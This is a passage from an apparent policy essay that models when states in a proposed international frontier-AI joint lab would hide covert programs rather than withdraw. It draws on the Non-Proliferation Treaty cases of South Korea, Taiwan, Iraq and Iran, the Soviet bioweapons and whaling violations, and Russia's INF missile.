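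In the basic version, each of N members withholds a share m(1 − α)/(NδQ) of its contribution, where m measures the noise in the signal, α the return on contributions, δ the members' patience and Q the severity of punishment. Harsher punishment reduces cheating but never eliminates it, because the other members can barely detect very small violations.

Bednar then lets members leave for a payoff of W. Retaliation hurts everyone, so members are most tempted to leave when it begins. If W is low, the option to leave changes nothing. If W is somewhat higher, members have to soften the punishment to keep one another in, and because they all know this beforehand, they also cheat more in good times. If W is higher still, no stable union is possible, even though a well-run one would be worth more to each member than independence. Members gain from being able to leave only when W exceeds the value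 of a well-run union. She concludes that members of a union worth having should agree to make leaving as unattractive as they can.

In the model above, W is A − E. Bednar's result matters for hiding because it identifies a limit on S. If the partners can penalize only members, a state caught with a secret program could resign and incur E instead of S, so S could never exceed E. A concealment surcharge would then be impossible. In the example with q = 0.3, designers who could not improve detection would have to raise the exit penalty above 90, as Bednar advises, and doing so would prevent hiding. To impose a surcharge, the partners need penalties that still apply after a state leaves the joint lab, such as sanctions under their own national laws or the seizure of assets the state deposited when it joined.

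Her model is less informative about a single large violation. In it, all members are alike, they cheat by degrees, and the punishment falls on everyone. A covert AI program would more likely involve one government breaking one central promise, and that government might judge the program valuable enough to risk any punishment its partners could realistically carry out.

Huysmans and Crombez (2019) defend a more moderate charge in *Making exit costly but efficient*. A region that wants to secede from a federation can use an exit clause or break away by force, and it will choose whichever costs it less. Ideally, they would charge the region for the benefits the other members lose when it leaves and for those members' costs of separating. But they would cap the charge so that leaving under the clause never costs more than breaking away by force. Their evidence is thin. Montenegro left its union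 with Serbia peacefully under an exit clause in 2006, but they had no direct test of their proposal because no federal constitution yet offers exit in return for a payment.

They don't consider hiding, but their reasoning about the cap also applies here. In the example with q = 0.3 and S = 30, an exit penalty above 42 doesn't make the state comply, because it hides instead of leaving openly. With a cap of 42, the state would leave openly. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports tolerating some departures. In its model, where governments are unsure of their future domestic politics, the best level of cooperation never rules out exit entirely. Even one departure would be damaging to a joint lab that exists to hold a monopoly on frontier AI, so its designers have more reason to invest in detection or impose a surcharge.

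### Unequal information and unreliable penalties

The model assumes that everyone knows all the numbers. In practice, the partners would have to guess how much a member wants its own program and how well it could hide one. The hiding range covers different penalties for different members, so a single exit penalty could be safely above it for one member and within it for another.

The dissatisfied member would also have to guess the detection probability, and it acts on that guess. If it puts q at 0.3 when the truth is 0.6, and S is 30, it will start a covert program that yields 16 on average when complying would have yielded 40. Partners might prevent this mistake by demonstrating what their inspectors can find, but this would also teach careful hiders what to avoid. The value of A may also change, because a member that suspects a partner of hiding a program will probably want its own more.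 An exit penalty that drives one state into hiding could therefore make others more likely to follow.

The penalties may be uncertain. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) called what happens after detection the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

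Suppose the partners of a joint lab only shut down the secret program and expel the offender. S is then zero, and in the example with q = 0.3 the payoff from hiding is 67. Now suppose they have announced an exit penalty of 60 and a surcharge of 30, but the state thinks there is only an even chance that they will impose the resulting penalty of 90. The payoff from hiding is then 53.5, still well above the 40 from complying. Partners might well hesitate, since the joint lab loses an expelled member's money and chips, and sanctions hurt the countries that impose them.

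In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading and a following country that agree to pause frontier AI development, although either may secretly continue. A country that catches its rival cheating will resume development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk of catastrophe. In the paper's example, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost is 0.8, so the threat to resume is credible. A detection probability of about 32 percent is then enough to deter cheating.

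That figure should be read cautiously. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values countries place on survival and on strategic control. Deterrence here also means only that a country would do worse on average by cheating, and one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

### Hiding first and leaving later

In the model above, the state chooses only once. A state could instead start a secret program, stay in the joint lab until the program is ready, and then withdraw. North Korea took roughly this route with nuclear weapons.

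Hiding a program first and leaving later would make little sense if the exit penalty stayed the same, because the state could get the program's full value by leaving at once, without having to conceal it or risk discovery. But the penalty may well shrink once the state has a finished frontier model. A state that leaves early depends on imported chips and foreign data centers, and its partners have time to interfere. With a finished model, it needs less from them, and they may be reluctant to confront it.

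Call the exit penalty for a state that is ready E′. Hiding first and leaving later then pays (1 − q)(A − E′) − K − qS, leaving out whatever the state gains from membership in the meantime. It beats leaving now when

E > qA + (1 − q)E′ + K + qS.

A program meant to intimidate rivals or earn export revenue is nearly useless while secret, so in this example d is only 0.3. The other numbers are as before, with q = 0.3 and S = 30. Permanent hiding pays 30, so the state would rather comply. But if E′ is 10, hiding first and leaving later pays 44, which beats complying. The state then leaves at once if E is below 56 and starts a hidden program if E is higher. Without the two-stage option, it would never hide a program. A high E therefore discourages early departure in this case, but only a high E′ discourages preparing in secret.

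The earlier result about fixed penalties therefore needs a qualification. An exit penalty does not affect a state that plans to hide its program permanently, but it can deter a state that plans to reveal its program later, provided the penalty still hurts once the program is ready. Requiring members to deposit money or assets in advance might work, because a member that leaves forfeits its deposit even if it already has a working model.

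The choice also depends on how large a lead a defector can gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is more stable the less it raises the first defector's chance of winning a race. If the agreement works by restricting what members' chips can do, a state that has secretly prepared ways around the restrictions can gain a lead while the others are still removing the restrictions from their own chips.

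In Gan's model this danger grows with time, even if nobody cheats. Countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch the halted leader if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspections with a 32 percent chance of finding the program over 12 months would have only about a 17 percent chance over 5.7 months. A joint lab would face a similar decline in q if its members kept adding chips at home, since each year they would need less time in hiding to get ready to leave.

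Article XV's 12 months' notice and exit inspections would partly offset this. A state that gave notice would expose its secret program to a second search, with all its chips under scrutiny, before it could leave. It could avoid that search only by also breaking the withdrawal procedure, which would immediately alert its partners that something was wrong, though perhaps too late to stop a program already finished.

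## Hidden nuclear programs in states that could not afford to leave

The history of nuclear weapons is the fullest record of governments choosing whether to comply with an agreement, leave it or cheat while remaining members. The main agreement is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology. By Baker's count in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), this treaty or a regional one bars all but ten states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

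Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, the same grounds as in Article XV of the proposed superintelligence treaty. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the drafters started from the withdrawal clause of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, then added the requirements to notify the Security Council and explain the events.

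Article X of the NPT sets no penalty for withdrawal. A departing state does not have to return its reactors or submit to a final inspection, whereas Article XV would require it to disarm before leaving. In the model's terms, the exit penalty in the NPT's text is close to zero.

The real penalty for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is how other governments respond, and it varies greatly between members. A state that gives notice of withdrawal signals that it may be about to build a bomb, and its enemies have three months to act before the withdrawal takes effect. A state that relies on an ally for protection could lose that protection. South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Iran all had reason to fear one of these responses, and all four hid nuclear work while they were members.

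### South Korea

South Korea relied on the United States for nuclear protection, arms and reactor finance in the mid-1970s, and about 40,000 American troops helped defend it. It had started a nuclear weapons program because it feared losing American protection. President Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies should do more for their own defense, and by 1971 he had withdrawn some 20,000 troops over President Park Chung-hee's objections. A congressional inquiry reported in 1978 that a secret committee of South Korean officials had voted unanimously in the early 1970s to develop nuclear weapons.

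Park's government had signed the NPT in 1968 but had not ratified it, so the treaty did not bind South Korea in the program's first years. The government hid the program anyway. It planned to buy a research reactor from Canada to make plutonium and a plant from France to separate the plutonium from used fuel. It did not hide the purchases, but it concealed their purpose and the design work at its defense research agency.

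India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and prompted American officials to look more closely at who else was buying such equipment. Declassified cables show that by early 1975 these officials had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing a nuclear weapon. Canada would not sell South Korea a power reactor unless it ratified the NPT, and Washington also applied pressure. South Korea ratified in April 1975 but continued with both the French purchase and the weapons work.

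The United States then shifted its pressure from the treaty to the plant. In late 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider asked Park's officials whether the plant was worth risking American technology, finance and the wider security partnership. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that the United States would review the entire relationship if South Korea kept seeking nuclear weapons.

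No known document shows Park's government considering giving notice of withdrawal under Article X. He came closest in June 1975, when he told two American columnists that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection. After President Carter decided in 1977 to pull out ground troops, the foreign minister reportedly told the National Assembly that a sovereign state could reconsider its position if its security required it. Both remarks look like what Hirschman called voice, aimed at Washington rather than the other treaty members.

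The CIA reported in 1978 that Park had suspended the weapons design work in December 1976, although related fuel research went on. The effort wound down for good only after his own intelligence chief shot him in October 1979. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, cut back the research teams. Chun had taken power in a coup and wanted American recognition, which probably explains the decision, but this motive is an inference from the circumstances. (Some South Korean scientists later ran small undeclared experiments, which Seoul disclosed in 2004.)

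### Taiwan

Taiwan was even more exposed. Its government ratified the NPT in January 1970, then lost China's UN seat to Beijing in October 1971 and its place in the IAEA soon afterward. Inspections continued under an arrangement with the United States and the agency. To withdraw, Taipei would have had to notify a Security Council on which Beijing held a veto. Withdrawing would also have risked its American arms supplies and the fuel for nuclear power stations that produced about half the island's electricity by the mid-1980s. After Washington recognized Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taipei, Taiwan had no other protector.

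Taiwan began its weapons effort in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964, and its first detailed plan dates from 1967, before the NPT existed. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's and set up laboratories to work on plutonium. The reactor started up in 1973. Like South Korea, Taiwan declared the main equipment but kept its purpose and some of the laboratory work secret.

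American officials had suspected that purpose for years. When they confronted Taiwan in 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not separate plutonium. American experts who visited in 1977 were not satisfied, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor temporarily and dismantle the separation work. Chiang complained to the American ambassador that few other countries would tolerate such treatment. Washington did not relent, as the exit-and-voice game predicts when the complaining party has nowhere else to go.

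Taiwan's scientists tried again in the 1980s. They seem to have wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly if the leadership asked for one. But the CIA had recruited Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, and in January 1988 it brought him and his family to the United States. Chiang, by then president, died within days. American officials used Chang's information to demand that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, close the reactor permanently, and he agreed within weeks. Chang has said he feared that others in the leadership would actually build the bomb.

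No known record shows Taiwan's leaders discussing withdrawal. We can reasonably infer that they stayed because leaving would have meant losing American support, but nobody has produced a statement in which they gave that reason.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969. It had foreign suppliers and dangerous enemies, but no protector comparable to the United States. It was already at war with Iran when Israeli aircraft destroyed its French-built Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start.

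According to the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Saddam Hussein then released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned since 1979, and put him back to work that September. The two discussed whether Iraq should remain in the NPT. Jafar reportedly argued that Iraq's enemies would treat withdrawal as proof of its intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he is quoted as saying, and Saddam agreed.

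This quotation is the most direct evidence from any of the four cases that a government considered leaving the treaty and chose to hide its program instead, but it is second-hand. Reiter takes it from a 2000 book by the journalists Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory. He cites Jafar's own memoir, among other sources, for a different remark, in which Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb is therefore stronger than the evidence about why he stayed in the treaty. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* is a captured Iraqi record from October 1981. According to the catalogue summary, Saddam explained why he had expected the strike and why he wanted nuclear weapons. The summary mentions no discussion of the treaty.

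If the quotation is accurate, Jafar's reason for staying was his worry about what withdrawal would reveal, which had little to do with any penalty the other members had agreed to impose. The Iraqi case therefore casts doubt on the idea that softening the formal exit terms would discourage hiding, because Article X was already about as soft as such a clause can be.

#### What Iraq hid

Iraq had planned to cheat even before the strike, according to *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, by David Albright and Khidhir Hamza (1998). Albright was a former weapons inspector, and Hamza had worked in the Iraqi program and says he wrote the original plan. In the 1970s Iraq meant to buy complete facilities from abroad, with training, and either defeat the safeguards on them or build secret duplicates. At Osirak it planned to irradiate undeclared uranium and remove it before each inspection.

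Reiter doubts this would have worked. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site. The extra fuel use would also have alerted France, which could have cut off the supply.

After 1981, Iraq moved the work to places that inspectors did not visit. It began building a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium with electromagnets, and a replica at Al Sharqat. According to Albright and Hamza, the goal was two production units, each making 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. A separate team planned 1,000 gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and relied heavily on foreign help. Iraqi scientists also made a little plutonium by secretly irradiating uranium in an older Russian-supplied reactor.

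Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come partly from Hamza, whose reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the ministry in charge of the program, called Hamza a professional liar, and Albright himself later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and sees a sharper break in 1981. She concludes that the strike triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. She described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Her account and Hamza's may differ partly over what counts as a program. But if she is right, an attack on a declared facility in a member state did more to produce the hidden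 program than any cost of leaving the treaty.

#### How the program ended

Safeguards inspectors did not find the hidden plants. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and later that month its leaders ordered a crash program to make one weapon within six months, using the safeguarded uranium fuel for its reactors. The project had fallen several months behind when American-led bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright and Hamza estimate that Iraq was then between a few months and a year from a nuclear explosive. Reiter is more skeptical because several weapon design problems remained unsolved.

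Inspectors with far greater powers under Security Council resolutions uncovered the rest after the war. An account by the Federation of American Scientists describes the documents they seized between 22 September and 22 October 1991, which revealed much of the program. Iraqi officials forcibly took back most of these papers, held them for about six hours, and removed some before returning the rest. That year a British delegate told the IAEA that Iraq had clearly breached the NPT over a considerable period and had compounded the breach by concealing it. Until 1995, Iraq denied having had a weapons program.

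The discovery therefore came about a decade after Saddam's decision, and only because he invaded Kuwait for unrelated reasons. Without the invasion, he would have had more time to work in secret. Reiter cites Albright's estimate that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in February 1970 and began secret work on enrichment in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two large undeclared sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Building them in secret was not clearly illegal, because Iran's safeguards agreement, as Iran then applied it, required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors later found undeclared uranium imports and enrichment experiments, which Iran had been required to report. The IAEA concluded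 in November 2003 that the concealment had lasted 18 years.

American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons design work in late 2003 because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure. Iran kept enriching uranium, now largely in the open, and defended this as its right under the treaty.

There is direct evidence of why Iranian officials wanted secrecy, but none that they chose it because the penalties for leaving were too heavy. Iran told the IAEA that it had been discreet because the United States kept blocking its open purchases of civilian technology. Hassan Rouhani, then its chief nuclear negotiator, told a closed meeting of officials that Iran had meant to keep the program secret but spies had exposed it. He also said that talks with European governments had created a calm in which Iran could finish its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.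 Inspectors knew about that plant, so this remark shows the value of buying time rather than of hiding.

#### The threats to withdraw

Iranian politicians have often threatened to leave the NPT, and more insistently since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Members of parliament announced a withdrawal bill within days. Parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but Iran stayed in the treaty. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

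UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that Iranian lawmakers have registered ten proposals to withdraw from the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The foreign ministry has been more careful. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, from early October, quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member, but that political and expert circles were seriously considering withdrawal.

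Then in November a member of parliament questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the attacks, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, said lawmakers would urgently pass a bill once the state's leadership decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reproduces a Russian news agency post of 23 November with the same statement. The leadership had not announced such a decision by then.

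The lawmakers' complaint has some logic. For a state in Iran's position, the largest part of the exit penalty is attack, and Iran has already been attacked as a member. Once other governments have bombed and sanctioned a member, they have less left to threaten it with if it leaves. Threatening to leave may also help Iran press its demands while it negotiates with Washington.

Yet Iran has remained in the NPT. Announcing its withdrawal would start a three-month notice period and might give its enemies a reason to strike again. It could also embarrass Russia and China, with which Iran coordinates on nuclear issues. These are inferences from Iran's position, since the public debate reveals little about what the leadership thinks.

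### Technology, cover and time

States may also stay in a treaty for the benefits of membership, even if nobody would punish them for leaving. A member can buy reactors more easily, appear innocent, and gain time to work on its hidden program. If these benefits explain the four cases, the exit penalty may have mattered little.

| State | Ratified the NPT | Weapons effort began | Evidence on why it stayed |
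|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975 | early 1970s | Inferred from its dependence on the United States |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1967 | Inferred from its dependence on the United States |
| Iraq | 1969 | early 1970s (Albright and Hamza) or 1981 (Braut-Hegghammer) | Second-hand quotation from Jafar |
| Iran | 1970 | mid-1980s | Officials' statements on secrecy and time, not on leaving |

The technology explanation fits Iraq in the 1970s very well. Iraq's plan depended on buying whole facilities under safeguards, and France would probably not have sold a reactor to a state that had just left the NPT. The explanation fits the 1980s less well. By 1985 Iraq knew that it could not buy a replacement for Osirak, so membership no longer offered what it had most wanted. Reiter suggests that Iraq stayed because inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, which would make the whole program look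 finished. Using membership as cover in this way matches what Jafar reportedly told Saddam.

Technology also mattered to South Korea, which ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to get its Canadian reactor. But losing access to technology is part of the exit penalty, so the two explanations overlap here and can't be usefully separated.

Cover and time, by contrast, can reward hiding even where leaving carries no penalty, as in one of the model's examples. Iraq after 1981 seems to fit this case in one respect, since the treaty set no penalty for leaving. But cover was valuable to Iraq mainly because an openly declared weapons program might have been bombed. The same fear of attack was a reason not to leave, so the Iraqi evidence cannot separate the desire for cover from the fear of leaving.

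Exit penalties alone don't easily explain the secrecy, because South Korea and Taiwan both began their programs in secret before the NPT bound them. They feared the American reaction to a bomb, which would have been much the same whether they built it as members, former members or states that had never joined. An easier way out of the treaty would not have brought their programs into the open, because the United States, which protected both, would still not have accepted an open program.

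South Korea and Taiwan's grievances were about American support rather than how the NPT was run. No vote among the treaty's members could have kept American troops in Korea or American diplomats in Taipei. The prediction drawn from Hirschman is that concealment will be most common among members who keep losing votes. Because of these cases, it should also cover members who fear that a partner will abandon them through a decision made outside the agreement's procedures.

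The four cases also cannot show how often heavy exit penalties lead states to hide programs. They are known because someone discovered them, and a program that a state hid successfully and then abandoned would not be among them. By contrast, West Germany and Japan depended on American protection for decades as members, and neither is known to have run a secret weapons program. The penalty for leaving may have helped keep them compliant, or they may simply not have wanted the bomb enough.

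### What dependence gave the protector

All four states faced heavy exit penalties and hid their nuclear programs, but the programs ended differently. The United States stopped South Korea's purchase from France within about a year of deciding that the purchase was part of a weapons program. It shut down Taiwan's reactor within weeks of Chang's departure. Iraq's program ran for almost a decade and ended in a war, while Iran's enrichment survived exposure, sanctions and years of sabotage.

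Dependence explains much of the difference. South Korea and Taiwan depended too heavily on American support to leave, and Washington could withhold that same support if it caught them running a covert program. Their close ties to the United States also made them easier to watch. American officials followed the reactor and fuel deals and questioned the scientists, and in Taiwan they had a source near the top of the program. Safeguards alone were much weaker. Baker notes that the older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programs behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

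In the model's terms, dependence raised the exit penalty, the detection probability and the possible penalty for hiding. This should have made hiding unattractive, yet both governments tried it. They may have expected Washington to abandon them anyway, which would have left them with less to lose. They may also have doubted that Washington would carry out its threats, and the evidence suggests they were right. South Korea gave up the French plant and kept its alliance. Taiwan gave up its separation work in 1977, kept American support and started again a few years later.

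An ally caught in this way lost little more than the program itself. If a discovered state keeps its membership and faces no further penalty, hiding beats complying in the model whenever (1 − q)dA is greater than K. With the earlier illustrative values, that holds until the detection probability reaches about 86 percent. So a protector strong enough to end a hidden program may still fail to deter one, because it values the ally too much to punish it.

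If members of a joint AI lab depended on one another's chips, data centers and models, they would have leverage similar to what the United States had over South Korea and Taiwan. They could cut off a member caught running a covert program, and they would have some idea of where its hardware was because they had supplied it. But like the United States, they might not want to lose the members that were easiest to coerce into stopping.

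## Hidden programs under agreements that were easy to leave

Moscow ran large hidden programs under three agreements that were easy to leave. The agreements restricted biological weapons, whaling and medium-range missiles, and none set a penalty for withdrawal. South Korea and Taiwan hid nuclear work while depending on a protector they could not do without. If the heavy penalty for leaving made them hide it, hidden programs should be rare under agreements like Moscow's three.

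A government might hide a program to avoid the consequences of leaving an agreement, such as lost trade or a damaged reputation. It might also hide one because its partners will comply only while they believe it is complying, or because it wants to avoid alarming rivals, who would react to the program with or without a treaty. Making exit easier would weaken only the first motive, so the evidence about Moscow's motive matters as much as the fact that it cheated.

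### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

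A member can leave the convention on three months' notice. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introduction to the convention for the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, observes that the withdrawal clause reproduces the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike that treaty, the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

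At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a weapons program that dated from 1928. Part of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. According to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a secret effort, code-named Ferment, to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature.

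Together, Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents if war approached, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, though the stockpile still consisted of older strains.

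In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, the director of one of the main research facilities defected to Britain. American and British officials questioned him, and the following March their governments asked Moscow to shut the program down. They raised it again as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program while he was denying it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher.

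Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 under American pressure, but more defectors came out, and the American and British governments concluded that September that it was still running. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

#### Why the Soviet Union hid it

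Leitenberg asks why the Soviet leadership did this but offers no documented answer. The difficulty of leaving is a poor explanation, because the leadership approved the expansion before the Soviet Union had signed anything. The Soviet Union could have stayed out, as China did. China's representative dismissed the convention as a "sham", according to the U.S. Department of State's history of it. Staying out would have been awkward because the Soviet government had helped write the text, but it would not have required a withdrawal.

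A wish to keep other countries bound is a more plausible motive. Nixon had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and a later president could have reversed that decision more easily than a treaty commitment. But no document shows that Soviet leaders reasoned this way, and some may have thought the United States was cheating too. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret U.S. program.

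Historians disagree about how much this deception mattered. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as saying that the deception may have led to the great expansion of anthrax production. But Leitenberg's 2014 paper concludes, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. If Soviet leaders did believe the reports, they would have seen no American restraint to preserve.

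Secrecy also had a military use. Soviet scientists tried to develop strains that would escape detection and defeat an enemy's vaccines and antibiotics. An enemy that knew about the strains could have started work on countermeasures. The Soviet Union's delivery systems could reach Europe and China but not the continental United States, so an open program would have alarmed its neighbors in particular. These reasons for secrecy would have applied even if the Soviet Union had been outside the convention.

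Once the program existed, a small group of senior scientists, officers and military-industrial officials also kept it going, and the military regularly lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about it. The Politburo was already discussing destroying the stockpiles in 1986, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. A lighter exit clause would have made little difference to officials who were deceiving their own government.

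### Soviet whaling

The whaling convention of 1946 set up the International Whaling Commission, which limits how many whales its members may catch. A member can exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days. It can also leave at the end of June in any year if it gives notice by 1 January, and Japan left this way in 2019. The Soviet Union stayed in, but from 1948 its fleets killed far more whales than the limits allowed, and it sent the commission false records.

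The Soviet Union reported killing 185,778 whales in 40 years of Antarctic whaling but killed at least 338,336, according to corrected figures in *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). The paper estimated the illegal catch worldwide at about 180,000 and found that it had caused several populations to crash. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* later used newly discovered industry reports to revise the totals for that ocean, where Soviet fleets reported 169,638 whales between 1948 and 1979 but killed at least 190,183.

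The falsification was most extreme for some protected or depleted species. Clapham writes in a Vashon Beachcomber column that the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks when the true number was almost 49,000, about 26,000 of them in two years.

The commission's scientists had suspicions but no idea of the scale. According to NOAA Fisheries, the American government's fisheries agency, the Russian scientist and presidential adviser Alexei Yablokov told Brownell about the false reports in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Former Soviet whale biologists then helped to reconstruct the real catches, using data that some of them had preserved at personal risk. The largest illegal catches had stopped after international observers joined the factory ships in 1972, but some falsification continued. The observers were sometimes Japanese whalers on Soviet ships and Soviet whalers on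 Japanese ships, and each side had reasons to overlook what the other was doing.

#### Why an open objection was less attractive

The excessive catches came largely from the Soviet planning system, which rewarded fleets for meeting production targets even as whales grew scarce. Those rewards don't explain why the government hid the catches instead of objecting to the limits. Fear of a penalty can hardly have been the main reason, because neither objecting nor leaving carried one, and the Soviet Union did object openly in the 1980s after the commission voted to halt commercial whaling.

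The objection procedure suggests a better reason for the secrecy. When one member objects to a limit, the others get another 90 days to object too. If the Soviet Union had openly claimed thousands of extra humpbacks, rival fleets hunting the same animals could have claimed more as well. By cheating secretly, it kept its competitors within the limits and left more whales for its own ships. This is an inference from the rules, since the published accounts of the campaign focus on production targets.

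The true figures would also have shown the commission's scientists how quickly some populations were collapsing. The scientists might then have recommended lower limits for everyone, so hiding the catches also protected the legal Soviet hunt.

Whaling is the clearest of the three cases against the idea that exit penalties cause hiding, because members could leave with so little penalty. It is also the least like a joint AI lab, since whales had no bearing on Soviet security and a fleet can falsify its logbooks without hidden laboratories or power supplies.

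### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, and Russia took on the Soviet obligations after 1991. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events, according to the treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The right to carry out inspections lasted only 13 years. It expired in 2001, according to testimony by the former American diplomat Steven Pifer, published as Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*.

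#### Asking to leave

Russian leaders were open about wanting to leave the INF Treaty. Rademaker (2014), a former senior arms control official in the Bush administration, writes in *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised a possible withdrawal with his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, in 2005. Rose (2017), who worked on the issue at the State Department under President Obama, describes the Russian idea in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* as a joint withdrawal, which Washington declined.

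Ivanov tried again in February 2007, at a NATO meeting in Seville. Robert Gates, by then U.S. defense secretary, recalled the conversation in testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 114-315*. Ivanov complained that the United States and Russia were the only countries that could not have such missiles. He promised that Russia would place its own in the south and east, facing Iran and China, though Gates was not sure he believed this. Gates replied that the United States would not support ending the treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Gates*, which draws on his memoir.

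Ivanov and the chief of the general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, also called publicly for Russia to leave, the Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported. Baluyevsky complained too about American plans for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic. In October, President Putin threatened to abandon the treaty unless other countries joined it, according to *Russia threatens to leave missile treaty* (Agence France-Presse in DefenceTalk, 2007). Later that month Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the treaty at the United Nations, and Russia never gave notice of withdrawal.

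#### Testing in secret

American intelligence believes that Russia secretly developed the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* dates the start of this work to probably the mid-2000s and the first tests to the late 2000s.

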